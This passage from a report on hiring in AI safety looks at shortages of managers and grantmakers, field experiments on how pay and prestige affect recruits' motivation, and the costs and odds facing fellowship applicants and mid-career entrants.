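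Employers therefore want someone with years of management experience who already knows the field. They mostly find committed young people who have never run anything, or experienced managers who are new to AI safety. Several people who hire for these organisations believe a good manager could learn enough about the field in weeks. If so, employers are causing part of the shortage. One reader of the Generator participant's findings suspected that some young founders don't really want a senior colleague, because they would have to give up some authority.

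An expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates wanted the job. Programme managers run fellowships, workshops and similar projects, so a shortage of them also limits how many researchers the field can train.

Employers may prefer researchers for practical reasons rather than out of snobbery. The experienced recruiter who ranked leadership so highly would still choose a researcher who had moved into management over a business-school graduate with a career in technology management. He had taught researchers to be adequate managers, but didn't think he could give a manager enough technical understanding to set a team's priorities. However, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that adverts for leadership posts most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and put little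 weight on research.

### Why student organisers become researchers

Students who run AI safety groups at universities already do field-building. They recruit members, teach introductory courses and arrange events, which makes them natural candidates for jobs at organisations like MATS, but most want to be researchers instead. Many study computer science and can use it in research, and technical jobs usually pay better.

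Students can also see how to become researchers, because the usual courses and fellowships lead towards a junior research post. A student who wants to be a field-builder can run a good group, but the route from there to a job is less clear. Even in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which is for university organisers, the vast majority of fellows intend to go into research. Topaz and her co-authors estimate that Pathfinder and a few places on another fellowship, Astra, lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

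Most AI safety training is also for research. Topaz and colleagues counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven other programmes with about 300 places. Those seven cover journalism, entrepreneurship, American and European policy, communications, and university organising, and none is mainly for operations staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI suggested ways to prepare for a job. The programmes at the top of their list were all research fellowships, except for BlueDot's introductory courses and a European policy fellowship.

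This imbalance exists partly because trainees in operations can do more damage. A weak research trainee mostly wastes a mentor's time, but a weak operations trainee might forget to renew a colleague's visa. Organisations are therefore reluctant to take beginners, who then have no way to prove themselves.

Lack of interest can't be the whole explanation. A 2025 count found only three full-time fellowships for people who did not want to do research, and none accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. But those programmes may have attracted people who hoped to work in government or journalism, which have their own prestige, so the competition for places is weak evidence of how students regard operations.

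### Grantmaking as the hard case

Few people seem to work in AI safety grantmaking, though its influence and pay should make it easy to recruit for. Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation will support, and increasingly think up new organisations and look for people to run them. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, sets its pay near the upper end of what large foundations offer. Hazell, who worked there for two and a half years, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, but he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs would bring the total to perhaps 70 to 90. He expected them to direct more than a billion dollars in 2026, or tens of millions each.

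People in the field know that grantmakers have influence and treat them accordingly, but a good grant produces nothing under the grantmaker's name. When a grantmaker funds an excellent research group, the group gets the credit. Hazell, a grantmaker, thinks that people who know the field well underrate the work compared with research or policy. He took the job because it was the only safety job open to him at the time, he admired some of the staff, and he was running out of savings, not because of its prestige.

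In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving appealed for applicants. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The organization routinely hired fewer people than it had planned, and had just extended its deadline because too few had applied. A month later, a reader posted a rejection email from the same round, which also covered senior generalists. According to the email, more than 1,500 people had applied.

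Many readers were angry. The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker, complained that organisations beg for help, get thousands of very smart applicants, and then decide that none of them is good enough. He also named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. If such groups were easy to find, he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to spend its money. Others asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runners-up or accept less thorough investigations.

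Muehlhauser replied that generalist grantmaking posts often suit recent graduates, but that he could take on only a limited number without more experienced managers. Good organisations might lack money because they wanted other donors too, or because nobody had time to review their latest plans. The new staff would mostly identify gaps and find founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. A reader later pointed out that his four examples of recent graduates had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. This gives other graduates less reason to expect the same chance, though it doesn't show that he hired the four for their universities.

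Another reader questioned whether the field needs more grantmakers. He estimated that it had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and many of those workers are at companies or in government and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the estimate of 1,400 was too low, and that the better comparison was with the people who could work on safety if funded. This is fair, but it makes the case for hiring more grantmakers depend on how well they can create new projects. Hazell's best public example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. The grant was excellent, but one success doesn't show how often similar grants fail.

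The best explanation for the unfilled grantmaking posts is that employers are selective. An employer that rejects most of 1,500 applicants and still hires fewer people than planned has a high standard, justified or not. In operations, the lack of training probably matters more, because few people have had a chance to learn both management and the field.

Low status may discourage applications from the small group of people who already know enough about AI safety to pass a hiring round. Hazell, who ran hiring rounds, wanted more applications from this group, and a large number of applications from people new to the field doesn't show what the group prefers. Employers could find out by publishing how many of their applicants already work in the field and why people turn down their offers.

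## What studies of other occupations show about pay, status and motivation

The third premise of the argument is that differences in pay and prestige change who enters AI safety work. An employer could test this directly by advertising the same job at two salaries, deciding at random who saw which, and comparing the applicants. If anyone has tried this with an AI safety job, the result isn't well known. The experiment would also be hard to run, because applicants read the same few websites and talk to one another, so they would soon find out about both salaries. Most safety organisations also hire too few people in a year to distinguish a modest difference from chance.

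Ordinary hiring records are a poor replacement. METR raised its advertised salaries substantially between 2024 and 2026, but over roughly the same period Anthropic raised its own and applications to safety fellowships rose sharply. A change in who applied to METR could have come from any of these changes.

However, economists have run such experiments on other jobs that people do partly for their purpose. The best-known experiments concern public services in poorer countries. A rural health worker in Zambia has little in common with a machine learning engineer in San Francisco, but employers of both worry that better rewards will attract people who care less about the work.

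### Who enters as pay rises

Economists call the extra pay that a disagreeable job must offer a "compensating differential". A mine has to pay more than a warehouse that needs the same skills, because most people would rather not work underground. By the same principle, an employer can pay less for a job whose purpose people value. Low pay in an AI safety job is therefore not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

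In the simplest model, a candidate takes a safety job if *w* + *m* ≥ *v*, where *w* is the safety salary, *m* is the value she places on the mission, and *v* is her outside offer. The lowest salary she will accept is *v* − *m*.

Suppose six people could do the work. Two have outside offers of $300,000 a year, two of $600,000, and two of $1 million. In each pair, one person values the mission at $50,000 a year and the other at $450,000.

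| Outside offer | Value of the mission | Lowest acceptable pay | Enters at $200,000? | Enters at $400,000? | Enters at $600,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $300,000 | $450,000 | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $600,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 | No | No | Yes |
| $600,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | No | No | No |
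| $1,000,000 | $450,000 | $550,000 | No | No | Yes |

Two people enter when pay is $200,000, three at $400,000 and five at $600,000. The average value they place on the mission falls from $450,000 to about $317,000 and then to $290,000, but the number of strongly motivated people rises from two to three. A critic will correctly point to the lower average and conclude that higher pay has diluted the field, while a funder will correctly point to the larger number of committed people and conclude that it has helped.

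The middle salary, $400,000, gives the worst result. Raising pay to that level from $200,000 attracts only one more person, who has a weak outside offer and little interest in the mission. An employer who stopped there might conclude that higher pay doesn't work, although a further raise would have attracted a committed person who could earn a million dollars elsewhere.

Hiring a third strongly motivated person for $600,000 is expensive, though, because the two who would have come for $200,000 now get $600,000 as well. Even if the employer could turn away everyone else, its wage bill would rise by $1.4 million a year, from $400,000 to $1.8 million.

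The example assumes that motivation is unrelated to outside offers. In the model in Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi's *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), higher pay lowers applicants' average motivation if that assumption holds. It raises the average if more motivated people also have better outside offers, provided that the offers increase faster than the motivation does.

Three candidates with the same outside offers as before might value the mission at $50,000, $150,000 and $450,000, in that order. At a salary of $400,000, only the least motivated enters. At $600,000 all three do, and the average value entrants place on the mission rises from $50,000 to about $217,000. So theory alone is not enough to tell whether higher pay attracts less motivated people. That depends on whether people with the best commercial prospects also tend to care more about the work, which nobody seems to have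 measured for AI safety.

### When pay changes what the job means

How much a mission motivates someone also depends on the employer. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations such as public agencies and nonprofits, whose staff often believe in a particular mission. An employer has less need to tie pay closely to results when workers share its mission than when they don't, because workers who share it already want those results.

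This describes AI safety better than a general willingness to do good does. Someone who thinks the frontier laboratories should close might value a job at a campaigning nonprofit at $100,000 a year and a safety job at Anthropic at less than nothing. Besley and Ghatak also point out that good matches can make an organisation conservative. Researchers who joined a nonprofit because they believed in its method may be slow to drop it when new evidence suggests it doesn't work.

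A different problem arises if people do good partly for their reputation or self-respect. Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) that rewards then create doubt about why someone did a good deed. In the example above, everyone who takes a safety job at $200,000 is strongly motivated, so holding the job is proof of commitment. At $600,000, two of the five entrants care little about the mission, so holding it is much weaker evidence of commitment.

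A committed candidate who valued that proof would now value the job less. The one with the million-dollar offer would accept $550,000, so a salary of $600,000 is only $50,000 above her minimum. If the higher salary reduced the job's value to her by more than $50,000, she would not take the job, and tripling the original pay would have brought in only the two weakly motivated people.

Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to rewards that improve a person's image. Prestige could therefore weaken the signal just as money does, because once a safety job impresses everybody, taking one is no longer evidence of caring about safety. They show that rewards can discourage some good deeds and even reduce the total, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

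### Three recruitment drives

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents, who would report which public services were missing in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned a salary to each of the 106 localities where the government advertised. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, in 65 localities and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

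Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied career prospects instead of pay. Zambia's health ministry was creating a new civil service post for health workers in remote areas, and the team randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One promised contact with medical experts and a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. The other invited people to serve their community and become respected leaders in it. Both posters offered a kind of prestige, but in the eyes of different people, so this experiment comes closest of the group to testing status.

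The ministry interviewed 1,585 applicants, of whom 307 started work. All 307 trained for a year and learned the same facts about promotion before they began. Any later difference in their work should therefore come from who had applied (a selection effect), not from what they hoped to gain.

In Uganda, the nonprofit BRAC recruits women to visit households, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell soap and medicines for a small profit. Most do it alongside other work, and their earnings vary widely, so Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, could advertise the same job in three ways. Depending on her village, a woman read that she could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), up to 30,000 ($9), or at least 7,000 ($2). Deserranno asked 6,845 women what they thought of the job and gave another 4,863 the chance to apply. These details come from *Advertising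 Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials.

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed | Salary | Career prospects on the poster | Earnings on the leaflet |
| Applicants' ability | Higher with better pay | Higher with the career poster | Not the main concern |
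| Applicants' motivation | Slightly higher | Lower on average, perhaps by chance | Lower |
| Later work | Not measured | Better | Worse |

### Better applicants, and sometimes less motivated ones

In Mexico, the higher salary attracted more capable applicants. Applicants in the high-salary towns had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than those in the low-salary towns, and they solved an average of half a puzzle more on a twelve-puzzle reasoning test. They were also more conscientious and calmer. High-salary towns had about 26 per cent more applicants on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

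Applicants in the high-salary towns scored slightly higher on the main index of motivation for public service, which covers attitudes such as compassion and belief in social justice. But the index relies on what people say about themselves in a job application, and other measures gave mixed results. Applicants in the high-salary towns were more generous in a hypothetical sharing game, but about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that applicants had manipulated their answers. A cautious reading is that a 33 per cent raise did no visible harm to motivation.

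The Zambian career poster also attracted more able people, with better school exam results and more science qualifications. A quarter of them hoped for a higher-ranking post in the ministry, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw the community poster. The career poster group scored a little lower on a measure of attachment to their community, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the posters made no difference.

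The clearest example of the effect that critics of higher pay fear comes from Uganda, where women read leaflets that gave different figures for what a job paid. Deserranno found that the more the job appeared to pay, the less people thought it helped the community. Among women who read the lowest figure, 40 per cent thought that private goals and earning money came before social goals. The share was seven points higher among those who read the highest. More women applied when the leaflet gave a higher figure, and BRAC's summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* puts the increase at 36 per cent. But women who had already volunteered in health care, whom BRAC presumably wanted most, became less likely to apply.

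The higher pay could put these women off even if they weren't worried about their own reputation, because they knew little about the job and treated the pay as information about it. This differs from the effect that Bénabou and Tirole describe, and an employer could correct it by explaining the job better.

### What happened once they started work

Motivation matters to an employer mainly because it affects the work, and the results on work differ sharply between Zambia and Uganda. In Zambia, health workers recruited with the career poster each made an average of 94 more household visits over 18 months than those recruited with the community poster, who averaged 319. That is 29 per cent more. They also organised twice as many community meetings, and worked about the same hours.

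Their patients benefited too. Births at local health centres rose by 30 per cent relative to the other districts. In a household survey, about 16 per cent of young children were underweight in the career-poster districts, compared with 21 per cent in the community-poster districts. Lower malnutrition is much better evidence than a personality test, though the survey covered only 738 households and the malnutrition estimate is fairly imprecise.

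The ambitious recruits and the other group had similar dropout rates after 18 months. By 2019, only five of the original 307 had applied for the training they would need for a higher post.

In Uganda, the women who had read the highest pay figure carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers than those who had read the lowest. The women in the highest-figure group were also about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit after two years. J-PAL links the better performance of the lowest-figure group to stronger social motives. BRAC now plays down the pay when it recruits and describes the role as volunteering.

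Disappointment over pay could also explain the resignations. The leaflets changed what women expected to earn but not the terms of the job, so many of those whose leaflets mentioned 200,000 shillings a month must have been disappointed. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the same 14 points to an unpleasant surprise about earnings. If they are right, the high dropout rate is a reason to avoid exaggerated adverts more than good pay. A safety nonprofit that advertises $300,000 and pays it would not cause this kind of disappointment. The findings on how women saw the job and who applied are more reliable, because they come from before anyone had been paid.

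A promise of promotion can also disappoint people. *Promotions and Productivity* (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta, 2021) studied existing health workers in Sierra Leone, so its results concern effort, not recruitment. When the ministry linked promotion to performance, workers who expected a large pay rise from it became more productive. When promotion did not depend on merit, a larger gap between junior and senior pay made workers less productive. A career ladder at a safety organisation might likewise attract ambitious people and then demoralise them if only the founder's friends were promoted.

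### Why Zambia and Uganda differ

One reason is that Zambia's ministry had more applicants to choose from than BRAC did. The ministry received more than seven applications per post, and local panels selected mainly on ability, with some weight on ambition and community spirit. The people the panels hired through the two posters had the same average score for attachment to the community. BRAC had two or three applicants per vacancy, and a single officer chose among them. If higher pay made the applicants less motivated on average, BRAC had little opportunity to correct for that when hiring.

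Ashraf and colleagues suggest that selecting on ability also produced committed staff because able people usually have better alternatives, and so apply for a modestly paid health job only if they care about it. Likewise, among the six candidates, the entrant with the best outside offer at each of the three salaries is one who values the mission at $450,000, so an employer with one vacancy could hire her without asking about her motives. In Zambia, the strongest applicants seemed equally committed whichever poster they had seen, and only the weaker ones seemed less so, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

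The Zambian post was also clearly a public health job, even on the poster that emphasised careers, and Mexico's government was likewise clearly recruiting for public service. BRAC's job combined health visits with sales, so applicants could reasonably infer from a high income that selling came first. Higher pay seems to harm motivation most when people are unsure whom the job serves.

### Getting people to say yes

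A higher salary made applicants for Mexican government jobs more likely to take them. The government chose randomly whom to offer jobs to among applicants who had passed a basic reasoning test. At the lower salary, 43 per cent of those chosen took the job, and at the higher salary of 5,000 pesos the share was 15 percentage points higher. Few people refused outright at either salary. The share rose mainly because recruiters, who called three or four weeks after the exam, could reach more of the people who had been promised the higher salary. Presumably some of those they couldn't reach had found something else or lost interest. Safety organisations often take months to fill a post, so higher pay might help them lose fewer candidates in the meantime.

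Dal Bó and colleagues also found that pay mattered most for the least attractive postings. At either salary, about 80 per cent of people accepted a job within 100 kilometres of home. Beyond 200 kilometres, acceptance fell to 25 per cent at the lower salary but stayed near 80 per cent at the higher one. If the same holds in AI safety, raising pay would do more to fill unappealing jobs than to fill research posts that people already want.

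Combining applications and acceptances, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that each 1 per cent increase in pay raised the number of recruits by about 2 per cent. Their review of other research suggests that the effect varies too widely to apply this figure to another occupation. A 10 per cent pay rise at American veterans' hospitals increased the supply of labour by between zero and 2 per cent. The equivalent increase was 14 per cent for Norwegian teachers and, in the long run, nearly 39 per cent for nurses at American hospitals.

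The economist Alan Krueger studied applications for American federal jobs from the 1950s to the 1980s. When federal pay was higher relative to private pay, more people applied and the applicants were better. This was not an experiment, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. But the study covers a rich country with a large private sector, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation recruits under much the same conditions.

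### What scientists give up for freedom

Scientists may accept lower pay for reasons unrelated to any social mission. Sauermann and Roach describe a trade-off between publishing and pay, and cite Scott Stern's 2004 finding that companies that restrict publication offer higher wages. Stern used data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before choosing one. He had to compare offers made to the same person because the ablest scientists may get both more money and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between people. Among the offers each biologist received, the jobs with more freedom to do and publish science paid less.

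This makes mission motivation harder to measure. Suppose a researcher turns down $600,000 a year at a laboratory for $400,000 at METR. She may be giving up the $200,000 to reduce the risk from AI, or to be free to publish whatever she finds. An employer who assumed the first reason and began to restrict her papers might lose her unexpectedly.

The trade-off is also less clear in AI than in biology. AI laboratories restrict publication but also offer computing power and access to unreleased models, so higher pay often comes with better conditions for research. A researcher who cares more about experiments than about publishing can take the larger salary without giving up the work they value most.

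These comparisons depend on people knowing what they are choosing between. In the lecture slides *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) summarises the economist Paula Stephan's view that many scientists choose their careers because they love the subject, knowing little about how recent graduates have fared. A student who doesn't know what METR pays will not respond when it raises salaries.

### How similar AI safety hiring is

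Ashraf and colleagues would expect their Zambian result to hold elsewhere under three conditions. The job must have a social benefit that everyone knows about, the employer must be able to recognise the most capable applicants, and ability must be better paid in other jobs than in this one.

An able engineer gives up earnings to work at a safety nonprofit such as METR, so one who applies has probably thought about its purpose. The same engineer can join the safety team at a frontier laboratory without giving up salary or shares. Ashraf and colleagues expect that when able people don't have to give up earnings to take a job, they will apply whether or not they care about its purpose. A laboratory therefore has more reason than a nonprofit to check its applicants' motives.

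Employers can probably recognise ability in research engineers by asking them to write code or reproduce a paper. They find it harder with managers and founders, whose mistakes may take years to appear. Many safety vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, far more than each post in Zambia did, but often only a handful have the right experience. In those cases, the employer may have little more choice than BRAC had.

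The condition about social benefit is the most doubtful. Nobody in Zambia disputed that visiting sick children was good for them, but people in AI safety disagree about whether safety work at a laboratory reduces the danger or helps create it. An applicant who is unsure may take a very high salary as a sign that the job is mainly about the product, much as the Ugandan women did. This risk is greater for a new company that sells safety tools than for a well-known nonprofit, whose research anyone can read before applying.

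The sums of money are also on a different scale. The raise in Mexico was about $125 a month, and only 14 per cent of the applicants had a job when they applied. In the Zambian districts, about half of the people qualified for the post were out of work or working unpaid. We can't tell from these experiments whether an engineer who already earns $400,000 would care much less about the next $100,000, or would still care a good deal because she wants a house in San Francisco.

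Zambia's health ministry could also count visits and weigh children, so somebody would eventually have noticed if an ambitious recruit had neglected her patients. An AI safety researcher who cares mostly about her career might spend three years on a fashionable problem, publish well and win promotion while doing little to reduce danger. People in the field disagree about how much this matters, but an employer that can't measure results has to rely more on its staff wanting to achieve the right ones.

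## Who can afford to enter, and why jobs stay unfilled

Applicants in Mexico's recruitment drive had to sit one three-hour exam, whereas people who want to work in AI safety often spend a year or more on study, applications and temporary placements before anyone offers them a permanent job. They earn little or nothing for much of that time, so someone who would gladly accept METR's salary may be unable to afford the year before it. The simple model of salary, mission and outside offer leaves out this cost because it starts once a person has an offer.

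### The cost of each step

Suppose a 38-year-old software engineer in Leeds, with a mortgage and two children, decides to become a safety researcher. She begins with an introductory course and then teaches herself the methods. In a 2026 interview study of experienced professionals making this kind of change, most reported hundreds of hours of courses, applications, conferences and other preparation. If she can manage ten hours a week after work, 300 hours will take her seven months.

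Employers and fellowships want to see something applicants have made. One person in the interview study spent nights and weekends building tools for evaluating AI models, without pay. A student with a free summer can do this more easily than a parent with a full-time job.

Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS alone: four on the general form, thirteen on separate applications to mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task.

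For the programme that begins in January 2027, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks and cover their housing, meals and travel. These are good terms for a student, but the engineer would have to resign or persuade her employer to give her three months off, and free housing near the programme would not pay her mortgage. The stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year, less than a third of METR's lowest advertised salary for technical staff.

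Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About 80 per cent of applicants get one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and they usually work from MATS's offices or another approved place. By the time the engineer looks for a permanent job, she may have lived on temporary funding for nine to fifteen months.

How long a job seeker can go without pay depends as much on her household's spending as on her savings. With $24,000 in the bank, a single person who spends $3,000 a month could wait eight months for a job, while a family that spends $6,000 a month could wait four.

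Some routes pay much better. METR advertised a 16-week *Platform Engineer Intern* position for autumn 2026 at $150 an hour. For a 40-hour week, that is about four times the MATS stipend, but without the free housing that MATS provides. Anthropic hired more than 40 per cent of its first group of fellows full-time. But such places are few, and the METR internship was in person in Berkeley, California.

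Location matters at the last step too. METR advertised its main research post as on-site work in Berkeley, and its hiring process may include a trial there of about two days. It repays travel costs and pays candidates for tests and trials, except where visa rules or other restrictions prevent it. It has also told applicants it can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, under an exemption from the annual limit. These policies remove much of the expense for a foreign candidate, but one with children still has to arrange childcare for any trial and, if hired, move the family to California. Policy work can be more restrictive, because many jobs are in Washington or Brussels and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

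A fellowship may help even an engineer who already has the skills. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises a survey of 123 alumni, who credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV more often than with improving their skills. The alumni chose whether to respond, so the successful ones are probably over-represented. Still, if they are right, someone who can't leave home for three months misses the benefits that are hardest to get by studying alone.

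### The odds of winning a fellowship

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to the April 2026 review of safety hiring, which relies on its author's unpublished research. One programme with 129 alumni reports a typical rate of about 3 per cent. Two programmes that publish the numbers behind their rates are somewhat less selective. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 places for 240 applicants, or 5.8 per cent, and MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 5.7 per cent for summer 2026.

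| Stage of MATS selection, summer 2026 | People remaining | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited by a mentor to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut removed 1,187 people before the mentors' review and depended on scores that a language model gave to applicants' materials. Another 63 people finished on the waiting list.

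Fellowships that each accept 3 per cent of applicants may together admit a larger share of would-be researchers, because one person can apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 40 places. Each fellowship accepts 4 per cent of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 20 per cent of the people get one. Nobody seems to have published how many different people apply to the field's fellowships in a year, so their chance of getting into at least one is unknown.

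Being able to apply more than once helps. About 26 per cent of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and they did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. They may have improved, or those who came close the first time may have been more willing to reapply. Either way, a person who needs a salary soon can't wait for the next round.

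Beginners may also be unable to get into the most competitive programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships into a grid by how ready an applicant should be, and puts MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships in the most advanced group. The grid is rough, since an AI model helped to fill it in, but it suggests that some people will need two placements before they are ready for a job.

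A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. McAleese's estimate that technical safety staff grow by 21 per cent a year implies about 125 extra jobs a year, whereas research fellowship programmes expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. These figures overstate the gap, because he missed many laboratory jobs, some fellows attend more than one programme, and others replace people who leave. But even five times as many new jobs would employ only about 600 people. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the best-known programmes and those alumni faced less competition.

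### Who applies

The best data on entrants also come from MATS, but they cover applicants to one fellowship, not the field's workforce. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares men and women over four rounds. In it, "passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, or the nearest available measure of it.

| MATS round | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
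|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two rounds and a lower rate in the other two, and the gap in every round was small enough to be due to chance. Over all four rounds, 7.8 per cent of women and 8.2 per cent of men passed. So if women are under-represented among MATS fellows, the main reason is that fewer of them apply. These figures exclude applicants who gave no gender, more than a third of the total in summer 2026. Each round had between 11 and 25 non-binary applicants, too few for a useful comparison. The figures on race are even weaker, because most groups were small and many answers were missing.

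The table in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent between rounds 6 and 9, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44 to 35 per cent. The commentary beside the table describes the opposite trend. In round 10 the doctoral share apparently dropped to 8 per cent, but the categories for that round add up to only 75 per cent, so the drop may be an error in the data.

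Education is a poor guide to seniority, since a person whose highest degree is a bachelor's might be 22 or might have run a department for twenty years. MATS gives no figures on applicants' nationality, savings or parents' occupations, and no other fellowship or employer seems to publish them. There is good reason to think that a year of low and uncertain income keeps some people out, but there is no way to count them without that data.

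### What 18 career changers reported

The interview study is the most detailed evidence on people who try to enter later in life. In 2026 the interviewers spoke to 25 new people: 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who led organisations or worked in recruitment in the field. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields including technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

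At least three people had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three said they could afford the change themselves but knew others who couldn't. Three had obtained a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship, though one who eventually succeeded said such grants were hard to understand from outside the field.

Hiring took a long time. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two written tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. They would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. A process that long would also have used up the single applicant's $24,000. Another candidate spent weeks on forms and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with that work. Five interviewees said that employers greatly underestimated how long a good application takes.

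Many candidates also couldn't tell what employers wanted. Nine said they did not know which achievements or experiences counted, and three organisations admitted they found credentials from outside the field difficult to judge. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested how familiar candidates were with the community, including which events they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. A product specialist with ten years' experience was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build. A reader of the study, who had worked in public health for more than twenty years, had repeatedly heard that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

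Questions that test familiarity with the field are easier for a candidate who has spent several years in the community than for one who has spent those years running a hospital department. They may still be useful, because managers need to understand the field and familiarity is one sign that they do. But familiarity also suggests that a candidate had the time and money to attend events, so an employer that relies on it will partly select for people with savings.

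Seven of the professionals came to feel they could not keep up the effort. Former members of transition programmes said that colleagues with long experience in technology, business and finance had given up and gone elsewhere. Others stopped applying but stayed in the field. Five had turned to their own projects, including new companies and consultancies, and three were considering it.

These numbers show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, and people who have struggled to find a job are more likely to respond to an article about how hard it is. The interviewers did not separate people who had found work from those still looking, and they heard from only seven people on the hiring side. They are also testing their own solution, which gives them some reason to stress the problem.

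### Job security, an impressive title and reasonable pay

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* (2026) grew out of interviews with senior people who test and audit AI systems. Mid-career professionals repeatedly said they wanted at least two years of funding for their project, a job that would look impressive on a CV, and pay that was reasonable compared with what they could earn elsewhere.

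Two years matters because some people have a lot to lose. A 25-year-old can accept a six-month grant to find out whether she likes the work. But a 40-year-old with a mortgage would have to leave an employer that wants to keep her, and people in her position rarely do that for a project that may run out of money in a year. The essayist points out that even startups, which people don't join for job security, usually raise enough money for 18 to 24 months.

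The request for an impressive job is about prestige among future employers and professional peers. The essayist thinks they forgive odd choices early in a career but later expect each job to be a step up. An attractive post might therefore come with a $2 million budget, five staff to manage and partners at famous institutions. A small nonprofit with a one-year grant can't offer these, however important its research is, so its lack of money also makes its jobs less prestigious.

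The essayist suggests that employers should expect people to take a salary cut of at most about 50 per cent, a figure based on commercial salary data. Moving from the 90th percentile of pay to the 25th reduces a salary by around 40 per cent. Moving from a large organisation to a medium one, and then to a small one, reduces it by about 10 per cent each time. This leaves 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 49 per cent, of the original salary. The calculation is a reasonable estimate of how much less a small, low-paying employer pays, but the salary data can't show how large a cut people would accept.

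The essayist claims that the most capable people lose the largest proportion of their pay when they move to a nonprofit. Companies reward outstanding staff mainly through bonuses and shares, which can be worth more than their salaries, and most nonprofits offer neither. Suppose an ordinary engineer earns a salary of $200,000 plus $50,000 in shares, and an outstanding one earns $300,000 plus $400,000. A nonprofit that matched both salaries would pay the ordinary engineer 80 per cent of her former total compensation and the outstanding one 43 per cent. If it paid half of each salary, they would get 40 and 21 per cent.

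The reasoning holds as long as a company can recognise its ablest staff and pays them accordingly. But it applies to people who have already succeeded in industry. A gifted graduate with no shares to give up loses much less, which may partly explain why safety organisations attract young people so much more easily than experienced ones.

The essayist adds that foundations already offer these terms to their own staff. Open Philanthropy paid its senior programme officers $250,000 to $400,000, gave them real authority, and already had the money to keep employing them. It would be odd for a foundation to consider these terms necessary for its own staff but extravagant for its grantees. The essayist doesn't report how many people were asked or how many had turned down a job because it lacked these terms, so the main reason to accept the argument is that it sounds plausible.

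### Hundreds of applicants, and METR still can't hire

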